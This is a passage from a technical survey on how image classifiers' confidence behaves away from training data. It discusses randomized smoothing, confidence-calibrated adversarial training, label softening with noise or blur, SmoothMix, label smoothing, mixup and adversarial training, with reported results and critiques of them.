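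| Noise in training | Accuracy on noisy validation images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.7% |
| 0.05 | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| 0.10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| 0.15 | 98.0% | 76.9% |

At a noise level of 0.15, the networks classified noisy images as accurately as ever but misclassified almost a quarter of the clean ones. That error rate is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. In the kernel formula, by contrast, each clean image's own bump is highest at the image itself. The networks fail because they extrapolate into a region where the noise supplied no examples, and including some clean images in training is an obvious remedy.

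High dimension also affects the ideal posterior. Suppose an unfamiliar image is 10.0 from the nearest training image of one class and 10.1 from the nearest of another, and that no other example matters. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the log-odds are $(10.1^2-10.0^2)/(2\times 0.25^2)$, or about 16, so a 1% difference in distance gives a confidence of 0.9999999. In this space the ideal posterior is overconfident on unfamiliar natural images too, and the band of intermediate confidence around the boundary between classes is very thin.

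If the noise had heavier tails than a Gaussian, confidence could in principle fade away from the data without a background term. In the two-point example, noise with density proportional to $1/(1+4r^2)$ at distance $r$ would give a confidence of 0.94 at $x=1$, 0.60 at $x=10$ and 0.51 at $x=100$. But in 3,072 dimensions, the density of the corresponding noise falls with roughly the 3,073rd power of distance. A 1% difference in distance then gives log-odds of about 31, even more extreme than with the Gaussian.

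### Averaging a trained classifier over noise

At prediction time, randomized smoothing runs any trained classifier, called the base classifier, on many noisy copies of an input and returns the class it predicts most often. The fractions of copies assigned to each class form a class posterior. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, also average the base classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predictions, which gives the posterior $\bar p(y|x)$ from the opening section.

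The purpose is protection against small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Let $p_A$ be the vote share of the winning class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ convert a probability to the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the input shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

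can alter the winning class. This $R$ is the certified radius. With two classes, noise of 0.5 and a vote share of 0.90, it is 0.64. A vote share of 0.99 raises it to 1.16.

For two classes, the base classifier that would lose the most votes when the input moves by $\delta$ has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Its vote share falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof doesn't depend on the architecture, so the guarantee holds for any base classifier. The guarantee is also tight, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond that distance.

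In practice the vote shares are estimates from random samples, which limits the radius that can be certified. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk of error. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, they can certify a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$.

The base classifier was trained on noisy images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, 49% of test images were certified as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5. At 224 × 224 pixels, that noise moves an image a distance of about 97. The certified radius is tiny by comparison, so the guarantee applies only close to the data, the first of the three regions described in the opening section.

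Salman and colleagues raised the figure to 56% by training the averaged classifier against the worst small change to its input. Their objective averages the probabilities over noisy copies before taking the logarithm, while ordinary noise training takes the logarithm for each copy and then averages. If the true class gets a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another, the average of the two cross-entropies is 1.20, but the cross-entropy of the average probability, 0.5, is only 0.69. Ordinary noise training minimises the first quantity, so it heavily penalises every badly classified copy, even though the averaged classifier's prediction depends only on the average.

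### Confidence as a measure of robustness

An ordinary network can classify an image with near certainty, yet predict a different class after an imperceptible change to the image. A smoothed classifier's certified radius grows with its vote share, so such a change can't overturn a prediction with a high vote share. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) bases a training method, CAT-RS, on this link. For each training image, CAT-RS estimates the share of noisy copies that the base classifier classifies correctly, and it treats images with low and high shares differently.

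Suppose the network classifies six of eight noisy copies of an image correctly. CAT-RS draws a random number $K$ from a binomial distribution with eight trials and a success rate of 6/8, so $K$ is 6 on average. It then trains only on the $K$ copies with the lowest loss, or on one copy if $K$ is zero. This pushes the network less to memorise copies in which noise has destroyed the object, and lets it keep a modest confidence on an ambiguous image. When $K$ is eight, which is common only for images the network already handles well, CAT-RS adds a second loss. It searches near each noise sample for the variation that moves the prediction furthest from a soft target, and trains on the worst one found. By default, the soft target is the smoothed prediction of another network trained on noisy images.

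Jeong and colleagues report larger certified radii than earlier methods on several image datasets, and better accuracy on images with common corruptions. In effect, the method adjusts the class probabilities around each training image according to how difficult the image is. But it adds noise only to training images, so it links confidence to robustness and not to how familiar an image is. If the classifier labeled an unfamiliar image of a house number as a truck, a large certified radius would mean only that small changes to the image wouldn't change that label.

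The same mathematics limits how fast a smoothed posterior of the averaging kind can change. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that, after conversion by $\Phi^{-1}$, an averaged class probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. If the probability is 0.99 at an image and $\sigma$ is 0.25, it is at least 0.91 at a distance of 0.25 and stays above 0.5 until a distance of about 0.58. This limit keeps confidence from dropping too quickly near the data, but ten units away it allows any value, so confidence there can either fade or stay high.

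### Where averaging cannot help

Averaging leaves confidence high wherever all nearby points get the same label, as in the opening section's one-dimensional example. If the base classifier gives "truck" a probability of at least 0.99 on every noisy copy of an unfamiliar image, the average is also at least 0.99, regardless of the number of copies. Cohen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the base classifier gives the same answer almost everywhere and the certified radius is therefore infinite.

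Smoothed ReLU networks can still be overconfident far from the training data. A ReLU network is piecewise affine with finitely many pieces, so its logits change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Noise of a fixed strength therefore changes the leading logit's lead by an amount that doesn't grow with distance from the origin, while the lead itself does grow. Wherever the base network's confidence tends to 1, so does the averaged confidence. In the earlier one-dimensional ReLU example, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the confidence at $x=10$ only from 0.99995 to 0.99993.

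One could combine averaging with a model of where the data are, and Saremi and Srivastava come close. They train a network to learn the density of noisy images, or more exactly its energy $\phi$, which is the negative logarithm of the density up to an unknown constant. (This $\phi$ is unrelated to the bumps above.) From it they compute the best guess, in the squared-error sense, of the clean image behind a noisy one $y$:

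$$\hat x(y) = y - \sigma^2\,\nabla\phi(y)$$

The base classifier then votes on these cleaned copies instead of the noisy ones. Cleaning moves each copy towards regions of higher density, which reduces the noise and makes the copies more like the images the base classifier was trained on. On MNIST, with adversarial training added, at least 95% of test digits were provably classified correctly at a radius of 1.0 and 81% at 1.5.

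The cleaning step has the side effect of moving unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data, as their example with two Gaussian clusters shows. If the clean data form clusters around +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise has the same standard deviation, then the cleaned version of a point at 2 is about 1.5, and that of a point at 10 is 5.5. In both cases the estimate moves the point halfway to the centre of the nearer cluster. Cleaning therefore gives no reason for the classifier's confidence to fall on remote inputs.

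The density contains the information needed to make a posterior fade toward uniform away from the data, but the method uses only the density's slope, which indicates the direction of the data. To decide how much weight to give a uniform prediction, a classifier would need to compare the density's height with some background density, and an energy known only up to a constant doesn't determine that comparison.

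### Can a network learn a given posterior?

All of these methods assume that a network can learn the class posterior that its training data imply. Ordinary datasets can't be used to test this because they contain labels but not the true probabilities. Khorasani and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with known probabilities. For each class, they trained a normalizing flow, a generative model that turns random noise into images with an invertible function and can compute the density of any image. They generated images from the flows and used Bayes' rule to calculate each image's class posterior from its density under each flow.

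The main dataset consists of generated images that imitate photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The researchers trained standard classifiers on these images and measured the KL divergence between the classifiers' predictions and the known posteriors. The divergence is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Training images | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.131 |
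| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.117 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.117 |

The ResNet came about six times closer to the correct posterior, while the vision transformer, without pretraining on other images, barely improved. The improvement evidently depends on architecture, and might also depend on details of the setup. For the larger ResNet-50, the same paper fits a much slower rate of improvement, at which a hundred times more data would reduce the divergence by only about 16%.

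Training on the known posteriors instead of single labels raised accuracy at four of five dataset sizes, by up to about one percentage point. Networks trained this way had an expected calibration error of 0.018, so a network can learn probabilities well, at least on average, when it has them as targets.

However, the task leaves little uncertainty to learn. The average entropy of the known posteriors is only 0.012 nats, and the best possible classifier would be wrong on 0.23% of images. A predictor can therefore do well by assigning almost all the probability to one class on nearly every image. The ResNet's remaining divergence of 0.026 is more than twice the entropy it was supposed to reproduce.

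Even that small amount of uncertainty is partly a design choice. For the animal images, Khorasani and colleagues apply a smoothing temperature of 500, presumably by dividing the log-densities by 500 before comparing classes. Small differences add up over the many dimensions of an image, as they do with the Gaussian bumps, so without some such correction almost every posterior would be close to 0 or 1. The probabilities are exact for the world the researchers define, including its temperature, but they don't measure how ambiguous real photographs of animals are.

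The evidence is also limited because the test images come from the same flows as the training images. A low average divergence therefore means that the network is close to the known posterior where the flows usually put their samples. A flow assigns a density to every possible image, including a house number or static, so Bayes' rule gives class probabilities for those images too. But the flows almost never produce house numbers or static, so the average divergence, like expected cross-entropy, hardly depends on the network's predictions for them.

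## Training labels that soften with distance from the example

Noise training keeps an image's label no matter how far the noise moves the image. A designer could instead mix the label with the uniform distribution, giving the uniform part more weight as the distance grows. In the kernel formula for noise training, this change alone makes the posterior approach uniform far from the training data.

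Let $\lambda(r)$ be the share of its label that a noisy copy keeps at distance $r$ from its training image, falling from 1 at $r=0$ towards 0. The best prediction at $x$ is again the average label there, weighted by the heights of the bumps:

$$p_k(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\left[\lambda(r_i)\,\mathbb{1}[y_i=k] + \frac{1-\lambda(r_i)}{K}\right], \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{\phi(x-x_i)}{\sum_j \phi(x-x_j)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the distance from $x$ to $x_i$. Because the weights always sum to 1, the nearest example still has almost all the weight far from the data, but its label is now almost uniform. In the two-point example, with $\lambda(r)=e^{-r}$, the probability of the class at +1 is 0.68 at $x=2$, 0.57 at $x=3$ and 0.50 at $x=10$. With unchanged labels, it was practically 1 at all three points.

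A real network still has to extrapolate, because hardly any noisy copies land at $x=10$. Noise of a fixed strength also puts nearly all copies of a CIFAR-10 image at the same distance from it, so they would get the same label. A training method therefore has to vary the size of the perturbation deliberately.

### An attack, a target and a threshold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, vary it by searching for harmful perturbations of each image. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. For each image $x$ in the other half, their method, CCAT, looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network most confident in some wrong class:

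$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\max_{k\neq y}\; p_k(x+\delta)$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the norm's limit $\epsilon$ is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The search takes 40 gradient steps and keeps a step only if it raises the confidence.

Ordinary adversarial training searches for the perturbation that minimises the probability of the true class. The search could end with a probability of 0.02 for the true class and 0.109 for each of nine others. The predicted label would be wrong, but a confidence threshold would reject the image because 0.109 is so low. CCAT relies on such a threshold, so it trains on errors with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

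The perturbed image then gets a softened label:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\,\text{one-hot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

The one-hot vector is the ordinary label, and $\rho$ sets how fast it fades. In the main experiments $\rho$ is 10, which makes the fade very steep. For ten classes, the targets are:

| Size of perturbation, as a share of $\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
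|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

CIFAR-10 images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, and a change of one level is about 13% of $\epsilon$. Nobody could see a change that small, but it lowers the target for the true class to 0.32. This label is meant to mark the image for rejection. It is wrong as a description of the image, since a truck with slightly altered pixels is still a truck.

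Stutz and colleagues chose a steep fade so that the prediction would already be flat near the edge of the ball and might stay flat beyond it. Raising $\rho$, which makes the fade steeper, from 1 to 10 lowered the error under attack on CIFAR-10 from 72.4% to 63.0%. On SVHN the best $\rho$ was 6.

At test time, the classifier rejects any image it classifies with confidence below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on clean held-out images so that at least 99% of the correctly classified ones pass. The threshold was 0.85 on MNIST and about 0.6 on SVHN.

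A CIFAR-10 test photograph will normally differ from every training photograph by much more than 0.03 in some pixel, yet the network's confidence on it still has to pass the threshold. So the network must have learned to distinguish the attack's perturbations from ordinary differences between photographs, not just to measure the distance to the nearest training image.

### Why the fading label costs less accuracy

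Adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on clean images. Stutz and colleagues prove that CCAT avoids this loss in a problem with only two inputs, 0 and $\epsilon$. A classifier could be right every time, since 0 always belongs to class 2 and $\epsilon$ to class 1. But each input lies within the ball around the other.

Suppose 70% of the examples are at 0. Ordinary adversarial training uses the larger of each example's losses at the two points, so the total loss is lowest when the model makes the same prediction at both, with a probability of 0.7 for class 2. The model then misclassifies every example at $\epsilon$, which gives an error rate of 30%. Making half the training examples clean doesn't change this.

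Under CCAT, the perturbed copies that move from one point to the other carry a uniform label. At $\epsilon$, the clean examples have weight 0.3, all for class 1, and the copies from 0 have weight 0.7, split evenly between the classes. Class 1 therefore gets 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. At 0, class 2 gets 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, so both predictions are correct.

If $p_0$ is the share of examples at 0, the error is zero whenever

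$$\lambda(\epsilon) < \min\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\,\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right)$$

The label must therefore fade far enough. With $\lambda(\epsilon)=0.5$, class 1 would get only 0.475 at $\epsilon$ and lose.

On CIFAR-10, the error rate on clean images was 8.3% for normal training, 16.6% for adversarial training with half clean images, and 10.1% for CCAT. After rejection, the rates were 7.4%, 15.5% and 6.7%. These results agree with the proposition, although CCAT's error rate before rejection was still higher than that of normal training.

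### Tests beyond the trained ball

The proposition does not cover inputs outside the ball, so experiments are needed to test whether confidence stays low there. Stutz and colleagues argue that training does not push a network away from the uniform prediction in that region, and they report that low confidence extended beyond the ball "in practice".

The error after rejection is the share of accepted test images, clean or perturbed, that the network misclassified. For each image, the error uses the worst result from up to seven kinds of attack with many restarts. The other attacks limit the Euclidean length of the change ($L_2$), the sum of the changes ($L_1$) or the number of changed pixels ($L_0$), or they alter only a narrow border of the image. The last row of the table gives the share of adversarial noise images that passed the threshold.

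| Test | MNIST: adversarial training | MNIST: CCAT | SVHN: adversarial training | SVHN: CCAT | CIFAR-10: adversarial training | CIFAR-10: CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ball | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Larger ball (0.4 or 0.06) | 100.0% | 11.9% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $L_2$ | 81.5% | 0.3% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| $L_1$ | 24.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
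| $L_0$ | 23.9% | 14.8% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Border | 73.7% | 0.2% | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial noise accepted | 100.0% | 0.0% | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The extrapolation worked well on MNIST and partly on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it failed against perturbations of twice the trained size. Even within the trained size, the attacks found a wrong answer that the classifier accepted for about 60% of the correctly classified test images. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, did better, with rates of 43.5% within the trained size and 81.0% within twice that size, though its network had about ten times as many weights.

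Almost all of CCAT's robustness comes from rejecting inputs when the network's confidence is below a threshold. Without the threshold, a strong attack made the SVHN network misclassify 91% of the test images. An attack that only lowers the true class's probability changed the predicted label of every MNIST image, but it left the network's confidence so low that the threshold rejected essentially all of them.

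CCAT is also hard to evaluate, because its confidence varies in a complicated way around each image and a weak search gets stuck. On SVHN, the 40-step search used in training produced an error of 4.0% when started from the clean image. Running it for 1,000 steps raised the error to 22.8%, and the worst case over all attacks and restarts was 39.1%. These figures are lower limits on the error a perfect attacker could cause. They suggest that training removed mainly the confident errors that a short search can find.

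The result on adversarial noise is the best evidence that confidence falls with distance from the training data. CCAT was never trained on static, yet it rejected every adversarial noise image on all three datasets. Rejection means that the confidence was below the threshold, but it could still have been well above the 0.1 of a uniform prediction. The test images start from random static, so the result does not show how the network responds to sharp photographs of unfamiliar objects.

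On CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, CCAT's mean error after rejection was 8.5%, against 12.3% for normal training. This average overstates CCAT's advantage because CCAT rejected every image with Gaussian or shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light), and these corruptions then counted as having no errors. CCAT therefore doesn't help a user who needs a grainy photograph classified.

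CCAT can't keep its predictions uniform arbitrarily far from the training data. It trains an ordinary ReLU network, so by Hein and colleagues' theorem its confidence still tends to 1 along almost every ray, no matter how the labels were softened near the data.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) criticises CCAT on other grounds, pointing out that the softened label sets the probability of the true class, while the threshold uses the largest probability, whichever class it belongs to. The two can differ on misclassified images. A network that matched its targets exactly would not have this problem, because no wrong class ever has a higher target than the true one. On CIFAR-10, however, the network was far from matching them. The paper proposes an additional output that learns to estimate the true class's probability and can be combined with CCAT.

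*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) also uses CCAT as a baseline and describes it as reliably rejecting perturbed inputs. CCAT's original results support that description for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10.

### Matching the label to the noise or blur

CCAT gives a nearly uniform label to images that a person would recognise at once. *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (Heinonen, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) softens the label only as fast as the image loses information. The noise added to the images, called data mollification, is borrowed from diffusion models, which generate images by reversing a gradual corruption.

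For each training image, the method chooses at random between noise, blur and no change, and draws a corruption level $t$ between 0 and 1. The average level is 1/3. Noise replaces part of the image:

$$x_t = \cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2}\right)x + \sin\left(\frac{\pi t}{2}\right)\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The pixel values are first rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, so the noise makes up a share $\sin^2(\pi t/2)$ of the total variance. The label loses the share

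$$\gamma_t = \left(\sin^2\frac{\pi t}{2}\right)^{k}$$

to the uniform distribution, where $k$ controls the speed. With $k=1$ and ten classes, the target for the true class is 0.98 at $t=0.1$, 0.775 at $t=1/3$ and 0.55 at $t=0.5$, where signal and noise are equal. At $t=1$ the image is pure static and the target is uniform.

At $t=1/3$, the standard deviation of the noise is half that of the pixel values, or about 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1 for CIFAR-10. That is four times the largest change CCAT allows, yet the true class still keeps most of its probability. CCAT's perturbations are chosen to mislead the network, so a smaller one can do more harm. The two methods also have different aims, since mollification is meant to classify a degraded image with suitable doubt and CCAT is meant to reject it.

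Blur has no signal-to-noise ratio, so Heinonen and colleagues measured the information left in a blurred image by its compressed file size. They increased the blur on a logarithmic scale, from 0.3 pixels to the full width of the image, which reduced the file size roughly linearly. The label therefore loses about $t^k$.

Taking probability from a corrupted image's label and spreading it over all the classes trains the network to be less confident, because the loss is then lowest at the softened label. If the label were cut to 60% and no class got the remainder, the image would only have less weight in the loss. The loss would be $-0.6\log p_y$, which is still lowest at $p_y=1$.

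The researchers combined mollification with several standard ways of altering training images. The table gives their results with TrivialAugment, which picks an alteration and its strength at random. In each cell, the first number is without mollification and the second with it.

| Dataset | Error, clean images | Error, corrupted images | ECE, clean images | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
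| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% → 4.0% | 12.1% → 8.0% | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.5% → 20.4% | 36.9% → 28.5% | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.12 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 33.8% → 32.2% | 70.4% → 59.2% | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.30 → 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 24.9% → 25.1% | 58.2% → 54.8% | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.13 → 0.15 |

Mollification made the networks more accurate on corrupted images in every row, and better calibrated on them in the first three. On ImageNet, calibration on corrupted images became slightly worse with every kind of alteration tested. For ImageNet, the researchers fine-tuned an already trained network for only ten epochs, so the difference could come from the shorter training or from the dataset.

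Heinonen and colleagues call the corrupted images out-of-distribution, but they are in-distribution by the definition in the opening section, and the main experiments do not include unfamiliar classes. A network that had learned only to estimate the damage to an image would have no basis for lowering its confidence on an unfamiliar image with little noise or blur, such as a photographed house number. The gains are therefore evidence only about degraded images of familiar objects.

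*Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) applies the same principle to other alterations, using softer labels for stronger alterations, such as crops that remove more of the object. It suggests that the lost probability need not go to all classes equally. If most of a truck is hidden, other vehicles could get more of that probability than animals, which would avoid the objection that a uniform prediction ignores resemblance.

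Siedel (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, reports that the original version of adaptive label smoothing improved both accuracy and calibration but covered only random cropping. Siedel finds that the benefits shrink when augmentations are combined. *SAFLEX* (2024) notes that each new augmentation needs its own rule for setting the label's softness from the augmentation's strength, and that some, such as generating images with a diffusion model, have no strength setting. SAFLEX instead learns the soft labels and the weights of the examples.

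### Part of the way to another class

In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) measure distance along a path towards a different class, for classifiers that average their predictions over Gaussian noise. They had found that such a classifier can become more confident as an attack moves an image away from its class. On CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the average probability of the true class fell from 66.4% on clean images to 10.7% after attacks of length up to 5, while the average for the strongest wrong class rose from 24.2% to 82.0%.

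A confident region of the wrong class close to an image limits the image's certified radius. SmoothMix tries to make such regions less confident. Starting at a training image $x$, it takes a few steps in the direction that most lowers the averaged probability of the true class, without limiting the distance to a fixed ball. It then trains on points between $x$ and the endpoint $\tilde x$:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = (1-m)\,x + m\,\tilde x, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = (1-m)\,\bar p(y|x) + m\,\frac{1}{K}$$

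Here $\bar p(y|x)$ is the classifier's averaged posterior at $x$, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1/2. With ten classes, if the averaged posterior gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the target for that class is 0.70 a quarter of the way along the path and 0.50 halfway.

In SmoothMix, the label never becomes uniform, because the path stops halfway to the endpoint. The endpoint sometimes looks like a real member of another class, and giving a convincing picture of a cat a uniform label would harm the classifier. CCAT can avoid this problem by keeping its ball small. SmoothMix moves farther from the example, so it has to soften the label less.

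The evaluation of SmoothMix used the average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for misclassified images. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.25, SmoothMix raised this average from 0.424 under ordinary noise training to 0.553. It also raised the share of images certified as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5 from 42.2% to 57.9%, and clean accuracy from 76.6% to 77.1%. With noise of 0.5, it raised the average radius from 0.525 to 0.715, but an existing method that makes predictions more consistent across noisy copies reached 0.720. Adding a one-step attack to SmoothMix raised its average radius to 0.737 and lowered clean accuracy from 65.0% to 61.8%.

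These results concern the region close to the training data. The softened labels cover short paths from training images towards other classes, and the main experiments contain no unfamiliar images. The results show that lower confidence between classes can make correct predictions near the training images more robust.

### Softening that ignores distance

Label smoothing, a common training technique, also mixes labels with the uniform distribution, but by a fixed amount $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and ten classes, the true class of every training image gets a probability of 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. This lowers the network's confidence near the training data but doesn't teach it which inputs are far from that data.

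Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of label smoothing, then tested how well they detected unfamiliar images from other collections of digits, clothes, scenes and objects. Smoothing lowered the detection AUROC at every strength they tried, and stronger smoothing lowered it more. Moderate smoothing nevertheless improved calibration, measured by ECE, on each training dataset's own test images.

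Lee and Cheon explain this by comparing label smoothing with training on outliers, in which a network learns to give uniform predictions on unrelated images. Label smoothing instead pushes predictions on the task images toward uniform, which brings the two groups of images closer together. Mean confidence on unfamiliar images could still have fallen while the AUROC got worse.

Soft labels do not always have this effect. Lee and Cheon also trained student networks, using only task images, on the predictions of a teacher that had learned from outliers. The students detected unfamiliar images about as well as the teacher. In one comparison, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.942 for the teacher and 0.945 for a student of the same architecture. The teacher's labels differ from image to image, and evidently carry information that a constant amount of smoothing does not. The method still needs outliers to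 train the teacher.

Mixup softens labels by blending examples. *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability* (2021) describes it as taking a weighted sum of two training images and the same weighted sum of their labels. The softening depends on how much the labels differ, not on how far the blend is from real images. An even blend of a 2 and a 7 gets a probability of 0.5 for each digit, but an even blend of two different 7s keeps a probability of 1 for that digit, even if the result looks like neither original. CCAT, by contrast, gave nearly uniform predictions between a 2 and a 7 in an MNIST example.

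In Heinonen and colleagues' experiments, mixup without mollification lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.0% to 4.1% but raised the ECE from 0.04 to 0.19. At least 0.149 of that ECE must come from predictions that were too cautious, because with an error rate of 4.1%, confidence can exceed accuracy by at most 0.041 on average. On corrupted images the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.22. The researchers say they struggled to get good performance from mixup, so other settings might do better. Their figures measure calibration on familiar classes, and a network that is too cautious about its own test images could still be just as confident about house numbers.

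## How ordinary adversarial training changes confidence

Label smoothing and mixup make a network less confident by changing its training labels. Ordinary adversarial training usually has the same effect, even though it leaves the labels unchanged.

### One label for the whole ball

Adversarial training solves a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\right]$$

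The inner part searches the ball around a training image for the point with the highest loss. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss at the point the search found.

Ordinary adversarial training keeps the label one-hot throughout the ball around each training image, so the loss reaches its minimum of zero only if the true class has a probability of 1 at every point of every ball. CCAT instead trains the class probabilities to fade to uniform with distance from the image. The loss in ordinary adversarial training has no term for inputs outside the balls.

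### Why confidence can fall all the same

A network that reached this minimum would be certain over a larger region than an ordinary network. There are three plausible reasons why real networks don't reach it.

Balls around examples of different classes may overlap, as in the two-point problem of Stutz and colleagues, and no prediction in the overlap suits both labels. Overlap is probably rare among photographs. With the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, two balls overlap only if the images differ by at most 16/255, or about 0.06, in every colour value.

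The network may also lack the capacity to fit every ball, even if balls of different classes don't overlap. Suppose a classifier has one input $x$ and its log-odds for class 1 are $sx$, so training can change only the slope $s$. Class 1 has examples at 1 and 0.2, and class 2 has one at −1. Ordinary training keeps raising $s$, because all three examples are on the correct side of zero. If an attacker can move each example by up to 0.5, the one at 0.2 can reach −0.3, where a steeper slope increases the loss. The total loss is then lowest at $s\approx 2.7$, which gives a confidence of 0.94 at $x=1$ and 0.63 at $x=0.2$. If training could also move the boundary to −0.4, the classifier would separate the balls, and further training would again push its confidence toward 1.

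Finally, the fit is harder to find because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change. Training may therefore stop well before the network has fitted the balls, even if it has the capacity to fit them.

There is little evidence for these explanations. The effect of overlap has been proved only for two points. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, cite earlier work in which larger networks fitted adversarial examples better, but that work concerned accuracy under attack rather than confidence. Neither they nor the later studies discussed below vary overlap, capacity or training difficulty to test which lowers confidence.

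### Seventy-one robust networks

The lower confidence is well documented. Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks that resist attacks, and compared them with normally trained networks of the same architectures. The networks classify CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet images. The comparison is imperfect because some of the robust networks had extra training data, while their normally trained counterparts on CIFAR did not.

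On CIFAR-10, the normally trained networks were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, right or wrong. The robust networks were generally less confident in both, and their confidence in wrong predictions was consistently lower. Under PGD attack, the normally trained networks were more confident when wrong than when right.

The paper also reports a mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the normal networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The first figure can't be an ordinary ECE. The normal networks classify about 95% of the images correctly, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.05. Underconfidence would have to contribute the other 0.62, which would put the average confidence below 0.4, and the paper's plots show higher confidence than that. The paper's formula for ECE includes an exponent $p$, but the paper doesn't give its value. A very large $p$ would make the result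 reflect the worst bin instead of the average gap, which might explain the 0.67, but this is a guess. The two figures are therefore poor evidence about calibration, and the paper also says that robust networks are not always better calibrated on clean data.

A network's confidence is also useful for flagging its errors. The next table gives the AUROC of four of the networks on this task, which is the chance that a correct prediction gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike the gradient attacks commonly used in adversarial training, the Squares attack makes random changes to an image until the predicted label flips.

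| Architecture | Training | Clean images | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Normal | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Normal | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Adversarial training greatly improved the ranking under PGD and slightly worsened it on clean images. The results for Squares are harder to interpret because the two robust networks in the table did clearly better than their normal counterparts, but Grabinski and colleagues conclude from averages over all the networks that robust and normal networks detect errors about equally well under this unfamiliar attack. They suspect that adversarial training overfits to the attacks it uses.

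Squares is also a mild test of confidence because it stops as soon as the label changes, when the predicted probability of the wrong class may be only slightly higher than that of the correct one. Ordinary adversarial training offered little protection on CIFAR-10 against the attacks of Stutz and colleagues, which search for confident errors.

### Underconfidence is not better uncertainty

Let $o$ be a network's average confidence when it is wrong, and $u$ the average shortfall from 1 when it is right. If its accuracy is $A$, then

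$$\text{average confidence} - A = o\,(1-A) - u\,A$$

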